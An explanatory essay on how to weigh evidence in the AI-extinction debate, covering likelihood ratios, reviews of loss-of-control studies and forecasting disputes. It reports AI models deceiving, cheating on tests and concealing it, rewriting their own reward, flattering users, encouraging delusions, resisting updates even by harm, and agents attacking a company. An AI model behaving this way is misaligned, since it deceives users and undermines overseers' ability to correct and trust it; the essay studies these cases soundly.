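Experts and superforecasters argued about extinction for months without converging, partly because neither group could point to an event in the next few years that would prove the other wrong. So a doubter can ask what the worried person expects to see before any catastrophe, instead of asking for a better estimate. Barnett and colleagues asked Yudkowsky and Soares for such predictions in a November 2025 essay about the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

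They wanted a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also makes predictions about today's systems. They called a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", though they agreed it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares cite almost no experiments in the chapter with the main argument, but devote about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an invented AI company.

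### Why good behaviour might mean little

Companies train AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives developers a system that behaves well in training, but little control over what it ends up wanting. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Prehistoric people did that fairly well, but their descendants invented birth control. An AI might similarly have odd drives that make it helpful to ordinary users today, but that it would satisfy quite differently if it had more power.

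*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a chatbot's friendly words are weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because developers have trained it over and over to sound friendly. A chatbot can likewise play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. The book's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It also warns that lessons from current language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because researchers may discover new methods or AI systems may redesign themselves.

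They do think that behaviour in strange or stressful situations is informative, and they list six kinds of case.

1. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said the released version behaved roughly like other models already in use.
2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
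3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. After an update, ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree.
6. Chatbots drew some users into delusions, psychosis and suicide.

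Yudkowsky and Soares think people should expect this if AIs have alien drives, but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. They focus on the delusions because a chatbot will readily explain that encouraging a delusion is harmful, and then encourage one anyway.

### Alien drives or human ones

Barnett and colleagues think all six cases support a different theory, that AIs have human drives. They point out that Hitler was a real person and that such behaviour is rare. They also argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, the two should have no objection to a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to a person.

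The two sides are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose that something like the Grok episode had a 30% chance if AIs have alien drives, a 30% chance if they have flawed human ones, and a 2% chance if it is easy to make them nice. The episode is then strong evidence against the idea that making AIs nice is easy, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but no evidence about whether their drives are alien or human. To show that it favours human drives, Barnett and colleagues would need to explain why it was more likely if the drives are human than if they are alien, and the fact that some humans are antisemitic does little to show that.

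S.K., in a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the essay, thinks some of the behaviour is hard to call human. xAI had allegedly only told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and hardly anyone would respond to that instruction by playing MechaHitler. GPT-4o and some Claude models also kept returning to spirals, and people have struggled to explain why.

It may not matter who is right about this. Replying to a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because that person would want different things from everyone else. The rarity of a failure is also reassuring only if the failure does limited damage.

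In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, a goal that leaves more room for error. This shift is helpful because people can test whether an AI follows instructions safely under pressure without first deciding whether its drives are human.

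### "No sign of trouble" and "consistent with my theory"

Barnett and colleagues' other main evidence comes from ordinary use. Millions of people talk to AIs every day and give them new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare anyone who remains suspicious to an office worker who thinks a colleague's homemade cookies might be poisoned. S.K. answers that no current model could survive without people or defeat them, so an AI that wanted to take over would have little reason to try yet.

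The cookie comparison is persuasive mainly because people have long experience of colleagues who bring in food, and almost none of those colleagues were poisoners. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligent AI, so the comparison can't show how suspicious to be at the outset.

How much good behaviour should reassure anyone is a separate question, and the answer depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a safe system has a 0.99 chance of behaving well in some test. If a dangerous system has a 0.9 chance of behaving well, good behaviour moves the odds towards safety by a factor of only 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. If a dangerous system has a 0.3 chance, the factor is 0.99/0.3 = 3.3. The table shows the effect on someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

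| Chance that a dangerous system behaves well | Confidence in danger after good behaviour | Confidence in danger after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 89% |

Seeing no sign of trouble is therefore weak evidence of safety whenever a dangerous system would probably have shown none either. Similarly, an observation that is merely consistent with a theory of danger is weak evidence of danger, because the rival theory may have made it at least as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the everyday usefulness of AIs is "not in tension" with their theory. They are right that this usefulness doesn't refute the theory, but in both rows of the table it counts against the theory, slightly or substantially.

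The top row also shows that they can reasonably treat bad behaviour as much more informative than good behaviour. Bad behaviour multiplies the odds of danger by ten in that row, because a safe system would so rarely produce it. But if they count the six cases as evidence for their view, they have to accept that a long run of stressful tests without such cases would have been evidence against it.

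About 24 independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would move the odds tenfold. A million friendly conversations with one model are not independent tests, because whatever makes it friendly in one will probably make it friendly in the next.

In these terms, a theory is unfalsifiable for now if every observation anyone can make is as likely on that theory as on its rival. If nothing about current systems can count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, then nothing about them can count in favour of the optimists' theory either. Barnett and colleagues can say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions about today's AIs, or that today's friendly AIs are direct evidence against it, but not both.

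Their complaint about timing is stronger. They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to act friendly, and said afterwards that their theory had always been compatible with this. After seeing a result, people easily overestimate how likely a theory made it.

People should be just as careful about giving credit for successful predictions. Some people credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing the failures of modern AI, such as reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how people score it. Another forum reader objected that researchers had seen this by 1998, when they rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away, and it rode in circles. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted more such failures, so predicting them does little to support Yudkowsky's more distinctive claims.

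### Would a dangerous system give itself away?

Whether 0.9 or 0.3 is closer to the truth depends partly on how well training controls an AI's motives. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

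S.K. replies that this fails for extramarital sex, which people have plenty of regardless of what their culture taught them. The two examples aren't quite parallel, since one is about what people believe and the other about what they do, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect just such a gap in chatbots. A forum reader objected on more technical grounds that developers adjust all those connections only through a simple score and a simple updating rule, which would easily fit into DNA, so they have less fine control than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

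How AIs become powerful also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will get only one try, because they can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to take over the world, and the ideas then have to work on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that the range between powerless and all-powerful is wide, and that it includes Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that range, where people will notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

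Yudkowsky and Soares compared slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which could wait to attack until they were all fully grown. If AIs in the middle range act on bad motives whenever they get the chance, 0.3 may be too high, but if they can wait, even 0.9 may be too low. This is harder to judge when developers train away every bad behaviour they notice, because doing so makes both dangerous and safe systems look better.

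### How good the existing evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the experiments themselves. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour, and they focus on AIs that seek power. They chose eight properties that would contribute to loss of control and examined 19 studies, making 25 assessments because some studies cover several properties.

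The researchers rated each assessment for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property rather than, for example, the model's memory of its training data. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Three of the researchers independently rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements.

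A single rating of "insufficient" makes an assessment speculative. Otherwise, the evidence is weak if most ratings are "caution" and strong if most are "reasonable". Weak evidence for a property makes it "weakly plausible", and weak evidence against it makes it "weakly implausible". The last column of the table shows how the verdict changes if the raters are stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Strict to lenient |
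|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 and 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the intended one only in training) | 1 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
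| Persuasion | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 and 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 and 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
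| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs for some purpose) | 6 and 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" for external validity. The only strong evidence was negative and came from a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tests of situational awareness. Strategic deception has the broadest support, but in most of the experiments on it, researchers prompted or strongly guided the model to deceive. It remains unclear how often a model would deceive people without such encouragement.

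The self-preservation studies have a similar weakness. In one, the researchers staged crises in which the model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing harm, so it may just have been solving the problem it was given. The reward hacking evidence is more striking. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and some went on to rewrite their own reward without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it.

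Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and which way it points, and they stress that it is not a probability. Roughly, someone who accepts the verdict should raise their odds of loss of control a little, but the verdict gives no starting point, so someone who begins at 1% and someone who begins at 60% can both accept it and still be far apart. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because there is no validated model of how the properties work together.

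The label covers evidence of rather different strengths. Goal misgeneralisation gets it from a single study that may not have measured the property at all, while reward hacking gets it from two studies that agree. The sensitivity analysis varies how strict the raters are but not the rules for combining their ratings. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours alarming results, though they point out that even this selection produced nothing stronger than "weakly plausible".

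The review was also out of date when it appeared. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only until August 2025 and covered models available up to the middle of that year, which they describe as a generation behind. This matters most for the negative findings. A model's successors can probably do whatever it could do in 2025, but its failures then are much weaker evidence of what they can't do.

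Better experiments may not solve the problem. The most realistic way to find out whether an AI can copy itself across the internet and evade its developers would be to let it try. Uuk and colleagues conclude that researchers who act responsibly may be unable to test the most dangerous properties with high external validity. "Weakly plausible" could then be close to the strongest verdict anyone can safely obtain, even if the danger is real. The same limit applies to evidence of safety, because running that experiment would be irresponsible even if researchers hoped the AI wouldn't copy itself. The lack of such evidence is therefore no reason to raise or lower the estimated probability of the danger, though Uuk and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for better evidence where that can be done safely.

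In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, which adds a case with real effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### What an experiment can establish

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence for their claims. They focus on research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and getting it requires changing the suspected cause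 and checking that the behaviour changes too.

In one good example of causal evidence, researchers found a pattern inside several models that seemed to make them refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing, and their general abilities hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments, some of them on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. They scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged the answers and the cutoff they used. They then trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. They also tested software meant to detect deception inside a model, and it often flagged sarcasm or the reciting of an actor's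 lines as deceptive.

These results affect the calculation in the earlier table, which assumes that a safe system behaves badly only 1% of the time. If harmless quirks or a faulty judge raise that to 8%, and a dangerous system behaves badly 10% of the time, then observing bad behaviour multiplies the odds of danger by 1.25 instead of 10. A study that reports misalignment therefore needs to show how often the same test would give that result for a harmless model.

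By this standard, both sides in the dispute over the book claim too much. "AIs have alien drives" and "AIs have human drives" are both claims about causes, but the six cases are mostly records of behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues think the evidence researchers need depends on what they use it to support. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further study, but showing that a critical system will stay safe in new conditions requires causal evidence. They accept that governments must sometimes act on weak evidence, and recall that calls for more evidence delayed tobacco regulation long after the harm was apparent. They object to describing weak evidence as if it were settled. They ask anyone who proposes a mechanism to say what would prove it wrong, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues asked of Yudkowsky and Soares.

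### Writing a fair request

A fair request for evidence specifies what would be observed, by what date, and how much it should change people's minds, all before anyone knows the result. If someone just says "Show me some evidence", they can decide afterwards that the evidence was the wrong kind, and the other person can decide that their theory allowed for whatever happened.

For example, a doubter might ask whether, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator will find a leading new model disabling its own monitoring in more than 1% of 10,000 test runs. The instructions must not suggest disabling the monitoring, and the model must be able to finish the task without doing so. These conditions rule out some of the innocent explanations that weakened earlier studies. The two people should also agree on who decides what counts as disabling, because the choice of scoring method more than tripled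 the measured rate in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

Next, they estimate how likely this result is on each theory. Suppose they agree that it is 50% likely if current methods produce AIs with dangerous motives and 10% likely if they don't. If the evaluator finds the result, the odds of danger rise by a factor of five. If not, they fall by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A doubter who now puts the probability of danger at 10% has therefore agreed in advance to move to about 36% or to about 6%.

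If the worried person gives the observation a 10% chance under both theories, this test can't separate them, and the doubter should suggest another before calling the worried person's theory unfalsifiable. Under the even-handed procedure for judging demands, the doubter must also give both numbers. The observation has to be one that somebody can responsibly make by the date, which rules out asking to see an AI spread across the real internet. If they can't think of a suitable observation, both should keep roughly the views they started with, and neither can count the lack of a test in their favour.

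## Weighing an informal argument against a formal model

When nobody can run a decisive test, a formal model and an informal argument may give different answers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, derived a rule for using both instead of only the one that looks more rigorous.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

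P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The formula follows from the rules of probability, because the argument is either sound or unsound and the catastrophe could happen in both cases.

In their example, the report looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. The reader puts the chance of a catastrophe, even if there is a flaw, at 1 in 1,000 as well. The chance that the report is sound and a catastrophe happens is then almost exactly one in a billion, but the chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

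The same rule also lowers high estimates. Suppose a model gives a risk of 90%, and a reader thinks it has a 50% chance of being sound and would estimate 10% without it. The reader's estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%, rather than the model's figure or their old one. Using 10% in the formula is right only if learning that the model was wrong would leave the reader's original estimate unchanged. If the model's most likely flaw is that it omits a safeguard, the reader should use a figure below 10%.

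### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation gets a number out of the model. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. The chance that the argument is sound is

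P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

If someone puts these at 99%, 95% and 98%, the argument has a 92% chance of being sound.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

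Only calculations have anything like a measured error rate. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though staff know that lives depend on getting them right. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable figure for a simple calculation by a careful scientist. For whole papers, they cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best journals do.

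These rates are only rough guides. A rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, and a retraction rate from medicine may not apply to physics. But even a scientist a thousand times more careful than these rates imply would make errors far more often than once in a billion.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues applied their rule to particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The usual reply is that the Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, some of which have more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by a group that assessed the Large Hadron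 Collider (LHC) near Geneva, relied on this argument and found no danger.

The risk estimate for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, shows how such an argument can go wrong. A 1999 paper put the risk from strangelets there at less than two in a billion per year, but its calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

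Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held.

The main worry about the LHC was black holes. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once, but this was a theoretical prediction. Evidence from cosmic rays didn't settle the matter by itself either, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Giddings and Mangano therefore gave several arguments that the collider was safe in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable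 TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Ord and colleagues group these arguments into three.

1. Several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay quickly.
2. A stable black hole would also have to lose its electric charge, since a charged one would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it. Physics that allowed it to stay stable would probably not allow this.
3. A stable, neutral black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would eat white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, even faster. Astronomers can see old ones that are still there.

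Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. But if they also rely on the same physics, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a mistake that undermines them all, they fail together about one time in 1,000. Adding more arguments helps much less when they depend on the same assumption.

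The third argument was the hardest to complete. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, explains that a neutron star's magnetic field might slow cosmic rays enough to make their collisions weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs are less dense and can also have strong fields, so only some of them count as evidence. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) objected that black holes might interact with matter more weakly than Giddings and Mangano assumed, and so escape from white dwarfs too.

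Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but thought it should not be the final word. They calculated that, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping the expected loss below 1,000 lives would require the second term of the formula, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume this without an argument.

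The physicists can fairly reply that most flaws in a safety argument would leave the collider harmless, as the flaw in the Brookhaven argument did. For a disaster to happen, gravity would have to be far stronger at tiny distances than standard theory implies, and black holes would have to form, survive, lose their charge and grow quickly. Someone could reasonably put the probability of all this well below 0.15%. But then the case for the LHC's safety depends partly on an informal judgement about how strange the universe is likely to be.

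### Does this make every estimate a guess?

As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a model can't supply the chance that it is wrong. It also can't supply P(X given not A). Another model built to estimate that probability would need a second term of its own, so the second term always depends on informal judgement in the end. In the one-in-a-billion example, the revised answer is essentially one guess multiplied by another. If the reader changes the chance of catastrophe given a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million, the total falls from one in a million to two in a billion.

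Critics who say that every estimate is really a guess are therefore nearly right about tiny probabilities but wrong about many others. P(X given not A) must be between 0 and 1, so the guess can change the answer only within the following limits.

| Model's figure | Chance the model is sound | Lowest possible answer | Highest possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | One in a billion | 0.1% |
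| 10% | 99% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 95% |

If a model gives a probability of 10% and deserves 99% confidence, guesswork can barely change the overall estimate. Nobody has such a model of extinction by AI, so the third and fourth rows are closer to the real situation.

The rule makes it hard to justify being very sure that AI is safe. Thorstad's estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.00002%. Someone who finds his reasoning convincing, but sees a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and would put the risk at 5% if it did, should estimate the risk at about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. The rule also makes it hard to justify being nearly certain of disaster, since any doubt about the argument for disaster lowers the estimate.

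One objection is that the rule seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also admit that their own paper may be wrong. A reader who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand would still put the risk at about one in 10 million.

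### Cotra's model and Yudkowsky's attack

A dispute about when AI would match people is a harder test of the rule, and events have partly settled that dispute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's account of the report and the argument it started, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

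Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI, and when companies would have that much. For the first part she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation that a human brain performs, and the most extreme was all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of the anchors and projected how fast available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. If the AI needs *N* times as much as was available in 2020, and the effective amount grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

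log *N* / log *g* years.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the approach without offering a model of his own. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thought that brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy, so the comparison was no better. Estimating the wrong thing in several ways and averaging the results would not help. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also cites Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did. (Somebody familiar with Open Philanthropy later recalled, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that its two other forecasting reports gave quite different dates, so the match may have been a coincidence.)

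His most useful argument was that an estimate of the computing power needed for AI, if based on the methods of 2020, will probably be too high, because researchers keep finding ways to build AI with less and rarely forget them. In terms of the rule, the 20-watt comparison is a reason to lower P(A), whereas this argument is a reason to expect AI sooner if the model is wrong. He gave few numbers, but according to Alexander he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Somebody in 2021 who gave Cotra's model a 50% chance of being sound, and accepted those odds if it wasn't, would have put the chance of AI by about 2030 at 30%, three times her figure.

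Carl Shulman defended Cotra's approach in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, arguing that computation deserved most of the attention because it had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few factors of ten. Christiano supported the approach with evidence from chess. Modern software would have let someone win the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But he added that software looked much more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not make good use of the extra computation.

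### How the two have fared

Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, Alexander traced most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had forecast spending and chip prices quite well, but they assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Effective computation therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's version, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

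Critics had mostly made fun of the anchors, but the growth rate had a larger effect on the date. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at growth of 3.6 times a year and under 12 years at 10.7 times. Being wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten changes the date by less than two years. Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, then adjusted it towards slower progress.

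Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but it is less clear whether he was right for the right reason. He had expected researchers to find a quite different route to AI, and Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models compute for longer before answering was such a shift, and concludes that Yudkowsky won the argument. It also objects to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. With five such inputs, the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this fails if one input has no connection with the answer. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by tiny worms called nematodes, and it is hard to see what they have to do with building AI.

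Alexander answers that removing the extreme anchors hardly changes the result. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens. The two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. This is a fair reason to lower P(A), even though the worms did not cause the error.

The result counts somewhat against both methods. The informal critic had the better forecast, but the model was close enough to the truth that correcting one number mostly fixed it. That number is easier to identify in hindsight, but some people did so early. The blogger nostalgebraist had singled out the algorithmic forecast as poorly supported, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that Cotra used single values for inputs that should have been ranges.

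One dispute is also too few to show that informal judgement is usually better than a formal model. Yudkowsky reports in the same essay that in 1999 he expected superintelligence around 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. His first example of a failed biological forecast is one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which put AI too early, in 2010. (Christiano thinks Yudkowsky misread Moravec, whose range seems to have run to 2030.) Anyone who concluded from Moravec's case that biological forecasts come out too early would have moved Cotra's forecast later, which was the wrong direction.

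### Which average to use

The model-error rule takes an average of the sources' probabilities, weighted by how much the reader trusts each source. Suppose one model gives a probability of 1% and another gives 50%, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be. The probability is then 25.5%. Many forecasters instead use the geometric mean of odds. Here the odds are 1/99 and 1, and the square root of their product is about 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

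The geometric method is much more sensitive to extreme figures. If the 1% becomes 0.01%, the ordinary average stays near 25%, but the geometric one falls to 1%. This can be sensible when well-calibrated people have each weighed all the evidence, because a very low figure suggests that the person who gave it has good reason for it. It is risky when the low figure comes from a model that may contain a mistake, because one overconfident model can pull the answer close to zero.

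The choice of average made a large difference in Bates's competition essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people for probabilities for the steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the chosen answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, and in about half the simulations the risk was below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

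A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose there are two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, because one low step is enough to make the product low. But the average is still 25%, the same as 50% × 50%, because the 81% case offsets the three low ones.

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, calculated that the ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Another example in the discussion shows why the choice of average matters. Someone's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average, but someone using the geometric mean of about 9% would refuse it. Bates replied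 that people should look at the whole distribution rather than either average, since it shows where research could reveal whether the world is dangerous.

That is good advice for planning research, but the share of "low-risk worlds" depends on how someone divides up the uncertainty. As one commenter noted, the same 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. Picking each step's answer from a different person also treats the steps as unrelated. If the high answers in the two-step example always occur together, the possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a model in which disaster occurs only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, a person with no reason to favour any particular figures should expect a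 higher risk than first appears.

### One long chain or many weak considerations

Some people distrust long calculations whichever average they use. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of making a decision in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means putting every consideration into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering the decision from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting how much any uncertain one can count.

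He imagined choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then cuts the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for various doubts. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but if the original was large enough, the space charity still wins. A cluster thinker counts that result as one point in favour of the space charity and notes that the more reliable perspectives all favour vaccination.

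Karnofsky's main complaint about sequence thinking is that one bad input can ruin the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worth buying and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of even one was 1 in 100,000, or if he overlooked an eleventh condition that improbable, his combined probability is far too high. Cotra's forecast later failed in much the same way, though less badly.

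The model-error rule already imposes a similar limit on probabilities. A model with a 10% chance of being sound can contribute at most ten percentage points to the probability of disaster. But the rule doesn't limit the stakes, whereas Karnofsky would stop a speculative argument from dominating a decision even if the claimed benefit were a million times larger. His cap protects people from Pascal's mugger, but he doesn't say exactly where it should be, and someone could use it to ignore any large danger that was hard to study.

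Karnofsky also gives weight to what he calls regression to normality, which means demanding stronger support for strange conclusions. This would stop a drunk person from acting on a clever argument for jumping off a roof, but it would also have made people slow to believe that AI was coming soon. Karnofsky admits that he was at first too dismissive of some arguments about global catastrophes, which looked to him like naive chains of logic until he learned how much work had gone into them. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and lays them out for others to criticise, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final decision.

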